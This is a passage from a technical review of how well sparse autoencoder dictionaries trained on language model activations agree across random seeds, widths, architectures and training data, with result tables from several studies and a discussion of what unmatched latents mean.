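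The last figure, 3.4%, comes from SAEs that had trained badly. At k = 256, 69.3% of the latents never fired, compared with 1.4% or fewer at the lower settings. Dead latents explain only part of the low figure, because the stable share was still only about 16% among the latents that did fire. Setting a separate threshold for each k, based on the similarity between unrelated latents, did not remove the difference either. The activations of Pythia 70M have 512 dimensions, so an SAE with 256 active latents uses half as many directions as there are dimensions. That is hardly sparse, and many different dictionaries could probably describe the activations equally well. In the GPT-2 experiment, even the highest setting used only about a tenth as many active latents as dimensions. The 3.4% is better read as a warning about very high k than as an estimate for ordinary SAEs.

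### Longer training helps, and reconstruction is a poor guide to how much

Gerasimov and colleagues also varied the length of training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share dropped early, to 9.8% at 1 billion tokens, and then flattened at about 8%. The stable share kept growing, though more and more slowly, so the additional training mainly stabilized latents that already reappeared some of the time.

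Stability increases much more early in training. Among the latents that Lim and colleagues could label as stable or unstable at k = 64, 15% were stable after 50 million training tokens and 76% after 1 billion.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. They used the same strict rule as Paulo and Belrose. The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs trained on layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2 2B. These SAEs limit the number of active latents across a whole batch of tokens instead of for each token.

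| Training tokens | Encoder and decoder matchings agree on a partner | Shared with the reference at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

Reconstruction quality barely reflected these differences. Ghosh and colleagues measured how much of the model's ability to predict the next token remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. On a scale where 1 is full recovery, the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens were on average only 0.007 below the reference, and those trained on 25 million were 0.002 below. Liu found the same pattern in smaller models, where reconstruction leveled off long before the dictionaries agreed. The other benchmarks that Ghosh and colleagues ran, including automated scores for how well a written description predicts when a latent fires, did not improve steadily with more data.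 A researcher relying on the usual evaluations could therefore mistake a dictionary with 2% agreement for a finished one.

The middle column of the table overstates how well the dictionaries agree, because two matchings can give a latent the same poor partner when every alternative is worse. In one such pair, with a mean cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, the latent in the small-data SAE responded to medical topics such as cancer, and its partner in the reference responded to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with a cosine above 0.8, both latents responded to comparative adjectives and adverbs.

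There are two reasons to be cautious about treating the 2% to 29% range as evidence about seeds. First, the amount of data and the length of training probably changed together. Ghosh and colleagues write that they held the number of optimisation steps fixed, but also that they used each selected activation once. With batches of 2,048, that would give about 2,400 steps for 5 million activations and about 244,000 for 500 million. Second, the dictionaries may have started from the same weights, since the latent has the same index in both dictionaries in two of the paper's three example pairs. Separately seeded SAEs might therefore agree less.

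Ghosh and colleagues prove that enough data would eventually make all dictionaries agree under certain assumptions, two of which are doubtful for real SAEs. One is that training gets close to the lowest possible loss. The other is that every dictionary that reaches this loss contains the same directions, apart from their order. The plateau at 8% suggests that at least one of these assumptions fails for some latents. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss having many local minima, so that the starting weights can determine where training ends up.

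### The effect of width depends on the model

Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on Pythia 160M agreed less as they got wider, and that SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on an MLP of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents. They conclude that SAEs seem to diverge with scale. But the Llama comparison also changes the model and the training text, so it can't show how much of the drop in agreement comes from width.

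*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* reports a similar decline within one family of SAEs. Two seeds matched on 91.8% of latents at a width of 512, 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768. The widest SAEs also had twice as many active latents, which would lower agreement by itself. However, the drop is much larger than those Gerasimov and colleagues saw when they raised k.

Gerasimov and colleagues' survey of three models shows no such regular decline. At layer 7 of GPT-2, increasing the width from 16,384 to 65,536 latents left the stable share almost unchanged (44.7% and 43.2%) and cut the unstable share from 8.0% to 5.1%. At the same layer of Pythia 160M, the unstable share rose from 6.2% to 46.8%. Too little training could explain the Pythia result, since the study's standard budget was 1 billion tokens at every width. Liu found that an apparent limit on width disappeared when the SAEs were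 trained for longer. Paulo and Belrose also used the same budget for their wide and narrow Pythia SAEs, training each on 8 billion tokens. None of these experiments shows how well wide dictionaries would agree if each were trained until its directions stopped changing.

Agreement can depend as much on layer as on width, so a percentage from one layer doesn't reliably predict the percentage at another, even in the same model. In GPT-2, the unstable share for dictionaries of 16,384 latents was 21.9% at layer 4 and 3.1% at layer 10. In Gemma-2 2B, it fell from 4.2% at layer 7 to 0.5% at layer 18. In Pythia 160M, however, Paulo and Belrose found roughly constant agreement across the middle layers and less in the early layers and the last one.

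### Predicting which latents will reappear

Training several SAEs multiplies the cost of a study. Lim and colleagues tried to predict from a single run which latents would be stable. They calculated six statistics for each latent:

- how often it fires
- how strongly it fires on average
- how much the reconstruction error rises without it
- the length of its encoder vector
- its encoder offset
- its "neighbor crowding", the mean cosine between its decoder direction and the ten nearest decoder directions in the same dictionary

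They then fitted a logistic regression, a simple classifier that combines the six numbers into one score. At k = 64 it reached an AUROC of 0.869, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen stable latent above a randomly chosen unstable one about 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Used alone, crowding reached 0.816, while firing frequency, which Song and colleagues had linked to consistency between runs, reached only 0.610.

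Latents in crowded regions reappeared across seeds more often than isolated ones. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, reasoning that every seed would have to find an isolated direction, whereas a crowded region would leave room for different arrangements. Latents in crowded regions may pass the 0.7 threshold because they can land near any of several neighbours.

The activations are evidence against that explanation. Stable latents and their best matches fired on largely the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, compared with no higher than 0.03 for the second-best match. Agreement was also higher in the most crowded tenth of the dictionary (0.95) than in the most isolated tenth (0.87). When Lim and colleagues ran the rotation control described earlier, crowding predicted the closest matches no better than chance. They suggest that crowded regions hold concepts important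 enough that every run learns many latents for them, but they did not test this directly.

The classifier can also be used on models it was not fitted to. The version fitted on Pythia 70M scored 0.846 on Pythia 160M, where a classifier fitted on that model's labels scored 0.852. On Pythia 410M the figures were 0.819 and 0.831. On GPT-2 small the Pythia 70M version scored 0.772 against 0.823, but only after Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's averages and spreads. Without rescaling it scored 0.414, worse than guessing, because the reconstruction statistic varies 142 times as much in GPT-2 and outweighed the others.

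These scores probably overstate how well the classifier would work on a whole dictionary. Lim and colleagues left out latents that matched in only one of the two other dictionaries, which are likely the hardest to classify. The classifier is also sensitive to training length, and scored at most 0.697 when fitted at 50 million tokens and applied at 1 billion. It could help choose which latents to check with more seeds, but it cannot replace that check when an important claim depends on the latent. Because it learns from agreement between seeds, it will also repeat any mistakes the seeds share.

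### Which percentages can be compared

The table gives the main results with the conditions behind them. All the thresholds are cosines of 0.7.

| Study | Model and site | Latents | Training tokens | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, sixth MLP | 32,768 | 8 billion | Encoder and decoder match in one other dictionary | 42% shared |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, sixth MLP | 32,768 | 8 billion | No such match in eight others | About 35% |
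| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, an MLP | 131,072 | Not stated | Encoder and decoder match in one other | 30% shared |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, layer 7 | 16,384 | 1 billion | Decoder match in at least 95%, or at most 5%, of 95 others | 52% stable, 10% unstable |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M, layer 3 | 8,192 | 1 billion | Decoder match in both of two others | 64%, 56% and 3% stable at k = 64, 128 and 256 |
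| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma-2 2B, layer 12 | 16,384 or 65,536 | 5, 25 and 50 million | Encoder and decoder match in a 500-million-token reference | 2%, 17% and 29% shared |

Measured agreement for the same SAEs depends heavily on how many other dictionaries they are compared with. In the GPT-2 experiment, an average latent had a match in 75% of the other dictionaries, so a study with two seeds would have reported about 75% agreement. A latent with reappearance probability p has a match in both of two new dictionaries with probability p², so under the rule that Lim and colleagues used, the published shares imply that between 64% and 73% of latents are stable. The published figure of 52% counts only latents with a match in nearly all of the 95 other dictionaries.

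This allows one rough comparison between laboratories. Lim and colleagues also trained three SAEs on layer 6 of GPT-2 small, with k = 64, 12,288 latents and 500 million tokens, and found that 57.2% of latents were stable. The comparable figure from Gerasimov and colleagues is therefore at least 64%, not 52%. Their experiment used twice as much training and found higher agreement, as the other results would suggest, but the layer, width and training text also differed.

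The 42% from Paulo and Belrose is best compared with the 75%, since both measure how often an average latent has a match in one other dictionary. Part of the gap must come from the stricter matching rule behind the 42%, which also tests the encoder directions. The rest could come from differences in model, site, width or sparsity, but the published figures do not separate these.

Changing the threshold can have an even larger effect. For BatchTopK SAEs on the language model Qwen3-8B, Ghosh and colleagues found that the 50-million-token dictionary shared 72.8% of its latents with the reference at a threshold of 0.3, 49.5% at 0.5 and 18.2% at 0.7. An undated post by EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, gives some support for the usual threshold of 0.7, reporting that it excludes more than 99% of the latents whose encoder and decoder matchings disagree. But that result comes from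 one pair of SAEs on Pythia 160M, and the best threshold may differ for other models.

Measured agreement can be much higher when latents are matched by their activations instead of their directions. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) compared SAEs trained with different seeds on TinyStories-1M, a tiny model trained on children's stories. About 1% of latents were shared when matched by decoder cosine, compared with 29% to 31% when matched by activation similarity, with a threshold of 0.7 in both cases. Many pairs of latents in these SAEs therefore respond to much the same text but have clearly different directions. For such pairs, a claim about when a latent fires could hold across seeds even if a claim about its direction does not.

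Some differences have no stated cause. The EleutherAI post describes what appears to be the same pair of Pythia SAEs as the paper, with the same rule, but reports 53% shared instead of 42%. It also reports that the unmatched share fell to 35% with a third SAE, a level the paper reaches only with nine. Gerasimov and colleagues give 52.2% stable latents for GPT-2 layer 7 in one table and 44.7% in another, for settings that look identical. Gaps of around ten percentage points between studies are therefore too small to interpret. Trends within a single study, such as the steady decline as k rises, are more reliable because the researchers changed one setting and kept the rest fixed.

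In all the experiments that changed only the starting weights, every seed received the training data in the same order. Lim and colleagues point out that this probably makes the dictionaries easier to match, and say they don't know whether the dictionaries would remain stable if the order varied between seeds. Two laboratories working separately would be unlikely to use the same order or exactly the same text, so the agreement between their dictionaries would probably be lower than the percentages here.

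## How much dictionaries of different width, architecture and training data agree

SAEs that differ only in their seed can make the same errors. If a TopK SAE merges two features because k is too low, a second seed may well merge them too, and the merged latent will look reproducible. Dictionaries that differ in width, architecture or training data share fewer possible sources of error, so agreement between them is better evidence than agreement between seeds.

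Disagreement, however, is harder to interpret. When two dictionaries differ only in their random seed, every latent in one could in principle have a match in the other. This is impossible when one dictionary has 131,072 latents and the other has 4,096, because one-to-one matching leaves about 97% of the larger dictionary without a partner. It makes more sense to check whether the smaller dictionary's latents are still present in the larger one.

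### Splitting and merging in wider dictionaries

Latents can disappear from a wider dictionary for harmless reasons. An SAE trained by Trenton Bricken and colleagues had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A larger SAE had three, which fired on letters, digits and encoded ASCII text within base64. Researchers call this feature splitting.

A wider dictionary can also combine properties that a narrower one keeps apart, as Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) show in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They imagine a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so it needs two active latents to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, so it needs only one active latent. Training favours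 the nine-latent dictionary because it rewards sparsity.

In this example, the measured agreement depends on the matching rule. If the six original directions are perpendicular and the "blue square" latent points midway between "blue" and "square", its cosine with each is 1/√2, or about 0.707. That is just above the usual threshold of 0.7, so matching by maximum cosine would count all nine combined latents as shared. A stricter rule that allows each latent only one partner above the threshold would count none of them, because each has two.

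To find out what real wider dictionaries add, Leask and colleagues developed a procedure called SAE stitching:

1. For each latent in the larger dictionary, find the highest decoder cosine with any latent in the smaller one. Below 0.7 the latent counts as "novel", and above 0.7 as a "reconstruction latent".
2. Add the novel latents to the smaller SAE one at a time. This usually reduces the reconstruction error, which suggests that they carry information the smaller SAE lacked.
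3. Swap in the reconstruction latents. Simply adding them usually increases the error, because the SAE then counts the same information twice. The researchers therefore link all pairs above the threshold and replace each linked group of small-SAE latents with its counterparts from the larger SAE.

On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, they used these steps to go from 768 latents to 12,288 in four doublings, and reconstruction improved on average at each step. In the first doubling, 657 of the larger SAE's 1,536 latents (43%) were novel. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE have cosine similarities of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller SAE's error was 22% higher on inputs where this latent fires than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's was 13% higher.

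An orphan in a wider dictionary is therefore weak evidence of an artefact, since the narrower dictionary may have had too few latents to include it. One-to-one matching is also unsuitable here. The remaining 879 latents all had a close neighbour among just 768 latents, so some of those 768 must have had more than one counterpart.

Leask and colleagues then tested whether the latents of a wide dictionary could be broken down further. They trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a 49,152-latent SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 "meta-latents" and used about four of them to represent each original latent. The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent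 from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. This supports the view that some latents in wide dictionaries are combinations of latents in narrow ones. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the listed parts probably don't fully account for the Einstein latent.

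### Latents that persist as dictionaries grow

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, by Kenny Peng, Jon Kleinberg and Nikhil Garg, gives more reason to expect dictionaries of different widths to agree. It assumes that every activation vector is a sum of at most K directions, called atoms, from a fixed list of M, where M is much larger than the width of the dictionary. The central result, the recovery principle, is that a dictionary with too few latents for every atom will still contain the most common ones.

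More exactly, let pᵢ be the share of inputs in which atom i is active. Let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all atoms beyond the m most common. A dictionary of m latents contains a close copy of atom i whenever

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so rarer atoms qualify and the common ones still do. Small dictionaries should therefore survive inside large ones.

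The proof assumes that training comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible loss, and that any two atoms often appear without each other. It also assumes that the atoms' strengths occur in every combination. This rules out the blue-square dictionary, because one fixed mixture of "blue" and "square" would reconstruct most blue squares badly. Finally, the SAE must allow exactly K active latents, but in real models nobody knows K or whether a fixed K exists.

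Peng and colleagues tested the prediction on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector for uses such as search. They trained TopK SAEs of widths from 512 to 131,072. Of the latents in the 4,096-wide dictionaries, 72.6% for one model and 69.4% for the other had a match in every one of the five larger dictionaries. Matching by activations gave 59.7% and 66.4%. These figures are high, given that two 4,096-wide dictionaries trained from different seeds matched on 87.0% of latents. Common latents were also more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

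The theorem guarantees much less than 70% persistence, so this figure is not a precise test of it. If the i-th most common atom has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the guaranteed number of recovered atoms grows only as the square root of the width. Persistence at this level fits the theory, but other theories in which common patterns are easy to learn would predict a similar level.

Leask and colleagues' results are compatible with this persistence, because they studied what the larger dictionary adds, while Peng and colleagues studied what it keeps. The two teams do disagree about very large widths. Leask and colleagues expect more combinations, while Peng and colleagues expect combinations to break up into atoms once the dictionary has enough latents and enough of them can be active.

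One example concerns inputs that start with the letter a. In a 512-wide dictionary, one latent fired on 88% to 100% of these inputs, depending on the second letter. At a width of 2,048, a latent with nearly the same direction fired on only 24% of the inputs starting with "ab" and 34% of those starting with "ap", because narrower latents covered those pairs. At 131,072, a latent again covered the whole group, firing on 93% to 100%. Someone who compared only decoder directions would have found a match at 2,048, although the name "starts with a" no longer fitted the latent.

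The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents as the largest. Too few active latents may therefore cause much of the splitting that researchers attribute to width. Leask and colleagues kept the sparsity penalty fixed as their dictionaries grew, so they did not test this possibility.

The evidence for atoms is somewhat circular. Peng and colleagues treat the latents of the 131,072-wide dictionary as stand-ins for atoms and then describe the smaller dictionaries' latents as mixtures of them, which cannot show that the largest dictionary's own latents are indivisible. They also tested only embedding models, and name the internal activations of language models as a next step.

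Extra width can also reduce agreement without making a dictionary worse at finding features. Song and colleagues showed this with artificial data built from 80 known directions. A TopK SAE with 160 latents recovered the directions well (mean cosine 0.95), but dictionaries from different seeds matched each other less closely (mean cosine 0.77). With twice as many latents as directions, dictionaries from different seeds can use the spare latents in different but equally good ways.

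The layer also affects how well latents carry over to a wider dictionary. In *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025) studied a small six-layer model that generates molecules written as text. They trained ReLU SAEs with 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 latents on each layer and looked for each latent's best match in a wider dictionary.

| Layer (numbered from 0) | Mean highest cosine | Latents with a match above 0.9 |
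|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | Over 80% |
| 3 to 5 | About 0.90 | 55% to 65% |

The drop in the last column looks larger than it is because 0.9 is a strict threshold. If 60% of latents are above 0.9 and the mean is 0.90, the other 40% must average at least 0.75, since no cosine can exceed 1. Many of those latents would count as shared at the usual threshold of 0.7. Varadi and colleagues suggest feature splitting as one explanation for the weaker matches in later layers but did not test it.

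### Changing the training text

Training an SAE on different text changes the activations it learns from, which can change its dictionary. Song and colleagues divided the known directions in artificial data into ten groups, made some groups more common than others, and trained SAEs with too few latents to cover them all. The number of latents each group received grew roughly as its frequency to the power 1.4, so a group twice as common received about 2.6 times as many. A different mix of topics could therefore change a large part of the dictionary, even if the model's features stay the same.

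Peng and colleagues measured the effect of training data by training SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text: all the datasets, those built from Wikipedia, those not built from Wikipedia, and the two parts of a random split. Between 26% and 59% of latents had a match, depending on which two collections were compared. Some pairs shared texts, which probably raised the upper end of the range, but changing the seed alone would have removed some matches.

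For comparison, the team matched principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. If SAEs agreed only because the different texts produce activations with similar overall variation, principal components should agree too. At most 15% of principal components agreed, and the median was 1%.

This baseline is useful but fairly easy to beat. When activations vary about equally along two principal components, a small change in the data can rotate both, so they fail to match even though they span the same plane. Training SAEs on artificial Gaussian activations, as proposed earlier, would be a harder test because it would compare SAEs with SAEs.

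Informal experiments on layer 8 of GPT-2 small also suggest that training text affects agreement more than the seed does. With 12,288 latents and matching by maximum decoder cosine, two dictionaries trained on the same web text with different seeds shared about 55% of their latents. One trained on the Pile and one trained on RedPajama, both general collections, shared 29%. One trained on RedPajama and one trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, shared 6%. Even so, SAEs trained on one collection reconstructed activations from the others reasonably well.

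Some of these failures are expected. Children's stories contain few legal citations, so an SAE trained on them is unlikely to learn a latent for legal citations, and the latent's absence should not count as a failed control. A fair test needs a second dataset that differs from the first but still contains many examples of the property.

### Whether an architecture agrees with itself

What counts as a sparse description depends on the architecture. ReLU SAEs penalise the sum of the scores, whereas *AbsTopK* (2025) shows that TopK amounts to a penalty on the number of active latents. JumpReLU, which sets a score to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned separately for each latent, also amounts to a penalty on that number.

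Researchers often confuse agreement between dictionaries that differ only in seed with agreement between dictionaries from different architectures. Two architectures could each be perfectly reproducible across seeds and still learn different latents from each other.

Studies of the first question contradict each other. Song and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data with 16 known directions in eight dimensions. Their TopK SAEs recovered the true directions with a mean cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard ReLU SAEs, and also agreed more between seeds. TopK again had the highest agreement when they trained several architectures on two language models.

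Paulo and Belrose found the opposite on GPT-2, where ReLU SAEs agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs. Gated SAEs, which compute whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires, also agreed more than TopK SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues also found more agreement with ReLU than with TopK. The table combines these results with those of Song and colleagues. The GPT-2 columns are for SAEs with 58 to 64 active latents per token.

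| Architecture | Mean matched cosine, Pythia 160M (Song) | Mean matched cosine, Gemma-2 2B (Song) | Stable latents, GPT-2 (Gerasimov) | Unstable latents, GPT-2 (Gerasimov) | Variance explained, GPT-2 (Gerasimov) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 | 52.2% | 9.8% | 89.2% |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 | 52.3% | 9.7% | 89.2% |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 | – | – | – |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 | 62.0% | 3.4% | 88.4% |
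| ReLU | 0.47 | 0.57 | 81.0% | 0.3% | 83.3% |

The teams' use of different scores can explain at most part of the conflict. In GPT-2, 81% of the ReLU latents had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in at least 95% of the other dictionaries. Even if every other cosine were zero, the mean highest cosine would be 0.81 × 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.54. Song and colleagues measured 0.47 on Pythia, although their one-to-one matching would lower the GPT-2 figure somewhat.

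Dead latents are a more promising explanation. Song and colleagues average over the whole dictionary, including latents that almost never fire, and report more of these latents in their ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs than in their TopK SAEs. If dead latents agree only at the chance level of about 0.15 and live ReLU latents agree as well as TopK latents do, about half of the ReLU dictionary would have to be dead to bring the mean down to 0.47. Scoring only the live latents would test this explanation. Gerasimov and colleagues, by contrast, trained with an extra loss term meant to reactivate dead latents.

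The choice of settings may also have favoured TopK. Song and colleagues tried several sparsity levels for each architecture and reported the one with the highest agreement. On Pythia, the best ReLU setting was the strongest penalty they tried, so a stronger one might have produced higher agreement. But on Gemma, the best ReLU setting was in the middle of the range, and TopK still had higher agreement (0.79, compared with 0.57 for ReLU).

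ReLU SAEs may also agree more because they reconstruct less, leaving out the parts of the activations that are hardest to describe consistently. Gerasimov and colleagues describe such a trade-off, and their data partly support it. Yet some of the advantage remains when reconstruction is similar. A ReLU SAE with 91 active latents explained 85.6% of the variance, and 76.4% of its latents were stable. A TopK SAE with 32 active latents explained 86.2%, and 61.9% were stable. JumpReLU also did better than TopK when both explained 90.2% of the variance, with 60.2% of latents stable for JumpReLU and 49.9% for TopK.

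The simplest difference between the studies is the model. Both results that favour ReLU come from GPT-2, and both language-model results that favour TopK come from Pythia and Gemma. JumpReLU scores 0.49 on Pythia and 0.74 on Gemma, which shows that an architecture's score can differ greatly between models. Running both teams' training recipes on one model would separate the effect of the model from that of the recipe.

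How an SAE is trained can matter more than its architecture. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared SAEs by how much removing single latents damaged Gemma-2 2B. Two JumpReLU SAEs from different developers differed greatly, with median damage of 0.51 and 2.06 on a logarithmic scale. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs of the same width differed only modestly, and in the opposite direction from a comparison across models. The experiment did not measure agreement, but it shows that differences in training can easily be mistaken for differences in architecture.

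TopK's near-perfect result on artificial data also depended on knowing the right k, which Song and colleagues set to the true number of active directions. In a separate test, recovery became worse when k was wrong, especially when it was too low. The published version of their paper still reports 0.80 for language models but limits its theoretical argument for TopK to an idealised setting.

For real models, the k that gives the most agreement may differ from the k that gives the cleanest latents. On layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B, Song and colleagues found the highest agreement for BatchTopK at k = 80, although they also tried 160 and higher. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) measured the similarity between latents within each dictionary for BatchTopK SAEs on the same layer. High similarity can indicate that latents mix several features. Similarity was lowest at around 200 active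 latents for BatchTopK, and at 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. A researcher who chooses k only to maximise agreement could therefore get reproducible latents that mix several features.

### Whether different architectures agree with each other

There is very little direct evidence on this question. Song and colleagues, Paulo and Belrose, and Gerasimov and colleagues all compared dictionaries only with others of the same architecture, so their scores cannot show whether a ReLU dictionary and a TopK dictionary contain the same latents.

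In the informal GPT-2 experiments, dictionaries with 12,288 latents were trained on web text. TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries shared 54% of their latents, TopK and JumpReLU 57%, and JumpReLU and BatchTopK 60%. Two seeds of a single architecture shared 55%, so on this text different architectures agreed about as much as different seeds. On TinyStories, different architectures shared only 43% to 45%, compared with 56% for two seeds. The dictionaries of different architectures may have started from the same seed, which could have made them look more alike.

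TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU are closely related methods because they all limit or penalise the number of active latents. ReLU and TopK would make a more independent pair, because their sparsity rules favour different descriptions of the same activation. A good experiment would train several seeds of each on the same model and text, with similar reconstruction quality, and then match latents within and between the two architectures. The within-architecture scores would show how much agreement to expect when only the seed changes, and any further drop between architectures would measure the effect of the sparsity rule.

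## What a failed match means

An orphan latent may be spurious, or the second dictionary, which should have confirmed it, may be poor. Similarly, when Edfors and colleagues could not confirm some antibodies with a second one, they traced the problem to the second antibody each time. The Pythia 70M SAEs in which 69% of latents never fired would have failed to confirm most latents, even real ones. A third dictionary can usually settle the question. If the first and third agree well and the second agrees with neither, the second is the poor one.

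Two well-trained dictionaries can also disagree, for reasons that have very different consequences for the orphan.

| Explanation | What happened | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Artefact of one run | The latent's direction comes from the starting weights and corresponds to nothing in the model | Other seeds rarely reproduce it, no group of their latents can stand in for it, and reconstruction hardly suffers without it |
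| No room | The latent captures a real feature that the other dictionary left out | The other SAE reconstructs badly where the latent fires, and improves when a researcher adds the latent |
| Split or merged differently | The other dictionary divides the same inputs among several latents, or covers them with a broader one | Those latents fire on the orphan's inputs, mostly one at a time if it is a split, and adding the orphan makes the error worse |
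| Different axes | The other dictionary spans the same subspace with other directions | No single cosine is high, but the latent lies almost wholly in the span of a few latents that fire together |
| Too little training | The directions were still moving when training stopped | The match appears when both SAEs train for longer |

The stitching procedure of Leask and colleagues provides the test of adding a latent.

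Having too few latents can produce orphans even when both dictionaries are the same width, because each seed may leave out different features. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 80 latents on artificial data built from 800 known directions. The latents had a mean cosine of 0.75 with their matches among the true directions and 0.60 with each other across seeds. Having too many latents also lowers agreement between seeds, but recovery of the true directions stays high. Comparing the two scores therefore shows whether a dictionary is too small or too large, but this only works on artificial data, where the true directions are known.

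Both problems can occur in a single dictionary, because common topics get too many latents and rare ones get too few. This may be why rare latents agree less. In Pythia 160M, Song and colleagues found a mean matched cosine of 0.51 for latents that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens and 0.96 for those that fired more than 26,700 times.

With longer training, some orphans gain a match. BatchTopK dictionaries in the same study were still becoming more similar after 250,000 training steps. But the share of unstable features in GPT-2 levelled off above zero, so too little training cannot explain every orphan.

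### The same plane with different axes

Suppose that a model represents some property with two numbers, so that the relevant activations fill a plane. Dictionary A describes the plane with the perpendicular directions a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0, 1). Dictionary B turns those axes by 45 degrees, which gives b₁ = (0.707, 0.707) and b₂ = (−0.707, 0.707). The cosines between them are:

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
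| a₁ | 0.707 | −0.707 |
| a₂ | 0.707 | 0.707 |

Both pairs span the same plane, but the cosine between any vector in one pair and any vector in the other has magnitude 0.707. The point (3, 1) is 3a₁ + 1a₂ in dictionary A and 2.83b₁ − 1.41b₂ in dictionary B. Since an SAE's scores cannot be negative, each dictionary would need four latents to cover the plane, one for each end of each axis. B would then use 2.83 of b₁ and 1.41 of the latent opposite to b₂. Both dictionaries reconstruct the point exactly with two latents. If the activations spread evenly around the plane, both sets of axes have the same training loss, so the starting weights determine which set an SAE learns.

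These latents would still count as shared, because 0.707 is just above the usual threshold of 0.7. In larger subspaces the cosines can fall well below that threshold. In four dimensions, dictionary B could use the directions (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½). Each has a cosine of absolute value 0.5 with every original axis, so all the latents are orphans even though the two dictionaries span the same space.

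Adding up squared cosines can show agreement that single cosines miss. The squared cosines between a latent and a set of perpendicular directions add up to the share of the latent's squared length that lies in their span. A latent in a plane, at 45° to each of two perpendicular directions, scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. In four dimensions, a latent that has a cosine of 0.5 with each of four perpendicular directions scores 4 × 0.25 = 1. A latent that has a cosine of 0.5 with one direction and is perpendicular to the rest scores only 0.25.

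### Evidence for shared subspaces in GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues applied this idea to the unstable latents in their 96 GPT-2 dictionaries. For one seed, they found the r perpendicular directions that capture the most of the unstable latents' squared length, then measured how much of another seed's unstable latents the same directions capture. The subspace spanned by one seed's directions was close to the corresponding subspaces from the other seeds.

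A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions alone worked about as well on a new seed as on the seed it was trained on, with F1 scores of roughly 0.67 to 0.73. F1 combines the share of unstable latents found with the share of "unstable" labels that were correct. Labelling every latent unstable would score only about 0.2. Unstable latents therefore tend to lie in the same region of the activation space in every run.

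However, that region is large, since the unstable latents have an effective rank of about 450 to 500 in a 768-dimensional space. A random 450-dimensional subspace would capture about 59% of the squared length of any latent, so agreement between such large subspaces is weak evidence about individual directions. The result also doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that the unstable latents from every seed cluster in the directions along which activations vary most.

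Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether low-dimensional structure is enough to cause instability, using artificial data built from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the directions were generic, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight directions. TopK SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 generic directions almost perfectly. The latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the subspaces they spanned were clearly more similar across seeds than random subspaces.

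The choice of axes in the plane probably cannot explain such a low figure by itself. If four latents are spread evenly around a plane, every direction in the plane is within 45 degrees of at least one of them, which is close enough to count as a match. The learned latents may also have mixed in directions from outside the plane or left part of the plane uncovered.

The reconstruction errors still contained some information about the 20 directions. The team took the activations on which exactly one unstable latent fired, added that latent's direction to the error, and clustered the results. This gave directions noticeably closer to the true ones. An orphan can therefore be a poor estimate of a real feature that a researcher could partly recover by other means.

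Gerasimov and colleagues say that their experiments don't prove that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

### What unstable latents respond to and how much they matter

In GPT-2, unstable latents mostly respond to how text is spelled. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model describe what makes each latent fire, and kept the descriptions that predicted its firing reasonably well. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3% of those of stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of the unstable latents' descriptions and 32.0% of the stable ones'. Typical unstable latents fired on words beginning with "Tor" or containing "cran", while stable ones fired on reflexive pronouns or on phrases such as "so as to". Given only the descriptions of 100 latents, GPT-5 classified them as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy.

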